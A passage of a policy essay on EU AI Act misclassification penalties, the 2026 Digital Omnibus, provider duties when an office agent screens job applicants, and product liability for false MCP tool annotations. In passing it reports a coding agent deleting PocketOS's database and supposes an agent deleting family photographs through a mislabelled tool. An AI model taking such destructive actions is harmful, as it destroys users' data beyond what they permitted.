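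Article 80 leaves the size of the fine to Article 99, which doesn't mention misclassification by name. The maximum fine is likely the one for most breaches, which Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 99 penalties* gives as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is whichever is lower.

That difference can leave a start-up with too small a fine to deter it. Suppose, with invented figures, that meeting the requirements costs €300,000. A large company that expects a €15 million fine has nothing to gain from a false label if the chance of detection is above 2%. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million faces a fine of at most €60,000, so it saves more than it would lose to the fine even if detection is certain. The authority's order to comply would deter the start-up more than the fine, because the start-up would then have to spend the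 €300,000 anyway.

### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 80 has applied since August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, but authorities can make little use of it until the classification rules apply. The Omnibus didn't postpone the part of the Act that contains the registration duty, but that duty depends on an exemption that isn't yet in force. The most sensible reading is that registration can wait until December 2027 too.

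There is no public sign that any authority has brought a misclassification case, and it is hard to see how one could before then. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, not misclassification.

Most systems already on the market in December 2027 will be exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, so providers have a reason to launch early and describe later updates as minor.

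In November 2025 the Commission proposed using the Omnibus to abolish registration for exempted systems, calling it a disproportionate burden on products that pose no significant risk. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January that providers would be more tempted to claim exemptions they weren't entitled to. In the final law, the European Parliament and Council kept registration, which they called "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they removed from each entry the short summary of the provider's grounds for claiming the exemption and the list of countries where the system is available.

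The data protection authorities had the better argument, since an entry costs little and an authority can't easily question an exemption it doesn't know about. Removing the summary was a mistake for the same reason. A competitor or a rejected job applicant can still look up the system's purpose and the condition the provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks the condition applies. The EU removed the summary in the same month that it began requiring chemical companies to explain their milder classifications.

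The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole charge of most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The office can fine these providers up to the €15 million or 3% ceiling for breaking any applicable provision, so Article 99's omission of misclassification matters less for them. It must also publish its decisions and name the companies, which could hurt a well-known provider more than the fine.

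### An office agent that rejects job applicants

Suppose a company sells an agent that handles email, calendars and documents, and declares that it isn't high-risk. An employer connects the agent to its recruitment software, which gives the agent a tool named reject_application, and tells the agent to turn down unsuitable candidates. Filtering job applications is on the Annex III list, so the agent now does high-risk work. The seller's description of the product largely determines who has to meet the requirements.

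| What the seller told customers | Who probably has to meet the requirements |
|---|---|
| It handles any office task | The seller, because "any task" includes hiring |
| It isn't for hiring, as all the seller's materials make clear | The employer, because it changed the purpose |
| It isn't for hiring, according to the terms of service, but the adverts show it screening candidates | The seller, because the adverts promote that use |

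The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Under Article 25, anyone who changes that purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations.

The first and third rows are based on the draft guidelines. The European Commission would treat a product marketed for general use as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently excludes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts more weight on the user, who chooses the specific use and may therefore become the provider. It is uncertain whether connecting a single tool is enough to change the purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

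If the Commission's reading holds, many general-purpose assistants will count as high-risk because of how they are now advertised. Sellers can avoid this by ruling out use in hiring in everything they publish, but that moves the duty to employers, some of whom won't realise that connecting a tool has made them a provider.

The employer can't avoid the high-risk classification by dividing the work among several agents, with one extracting facts from CVs, another scoring them and a third sending the rejections. Under the draft guidelines, agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system. Having a manager approve each rejection doesn't avoid the classification either, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. That seems right, given how readily people approve prompts.

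If a recruiter had already chosen whom to reject and the agent only sent the letters, the employer might qualify for the exemption for a narrow procedural task. But McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes that the exemptions offer employers limited relief, because a recruitment tool that materially influences someone's career prospects is likely to be high-risk.

An employer that becomes the provider needs to know how the agent and the tool work. The seller has to share technical documents and known limitations, unless it clearly ruled out turning the agent into a high-risk system. The recruitment software company has to agree in writing what information and help it will give. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to requiring a tool's author to describe the tool accurately, although the Act doesn't mention annotations. Authors who offer their tools to the public under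 a free and open-source licence don't have to sign such an agreement.

The AI Act's label applies to a whole system and its purpose, so the office agent has the same label whether it is rejecting a candidate or reading a calendar. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database would normally not be high-risk, because writing software isn't a listed use. A host therefore can't use the label to decide whether to run a particular call.

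### Could a false "read-only" mark be a defect?

Under the Product Liability Directive, a victim need only show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. A developer who copied the wrong annotation by accident can therefore be as liable as one who lied. The directive covers software whether it runs on the user's machine or on a remote server.

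A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding this, courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, including its labelling, and how it might interact with other products. No court has yet ruled on whether an MCP annotation counts as labelling.

Suppose a developer annotates delete_file as read-only and non-destructive, so Codex skips its confirmation dialog and the agent deletes someone's family photographs. The owner could argue that nobody expects a read-only tool to delete anything, and that the developer knew hosts act on these annotations. The developer could reply that the owner never saw the annotation, and that the MCP standard requires hosts to distrust annotations from untrusted servers.

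The owner's argument is stronger if the tool came from a directory that requires accurate annotations, because the developer should then expect hosts to rely on them. If the server was unknown, the host's maker may be more to blame for relying on its annotations.

The owner also has to show that the false label caused the loss. Most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined run ordinary calls without asking, so they would have deleted the photographs even if the developer had labelled the tool correctly. The owner would then have to argue that the host was defective because it didn't ask, or that the tool was defective for some other reason.

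### Who could claim, and from whom

Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. This covers the family photographs but not PocketOS's bookings, so a company in its position would have to rely on its contracts or national negligence law. The photographs' owner may also have nothing to claim if a free backup exists.

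The rejected job applicant probably couldn't use the directive either. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper on liability for AI agents, describes earnings lost through a missed job as "pure economic loss", which the directive doesn't cover. The applicant might have a claim under discrimination law, depending on why the agent rejected them.

Interface also warns that it can be hard to trace the harm an agent causes to any one of the companies behind it. For a false annotation, the obvious defendant is the tool's developer. The host's maker can also be liable if it built the tool into its product or agreed to someone else doing so. According to the directive's preamble, merely making a connection technically possible doesn't count as agreement. It is an open question whether reviewing a tool and listing it in a directory does. If the developer is outside the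 EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the developer's EU representative, but a free server with an anonymous author may have neither.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it doesn't make a hobbyist who publishes a free server liable for a wrong annotation. If a company builds that server into a product it sells, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for the defect.

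Free software can still be commercial, for instance if the supplier provides it in exchange for personal data that it uses for advertising. A cloud company might publish a free, open-source server so that agents can use its paid storage. A court would probably treat that server as commercial because the company gives it away to sell storage, but the directive doesn't address this case directly.
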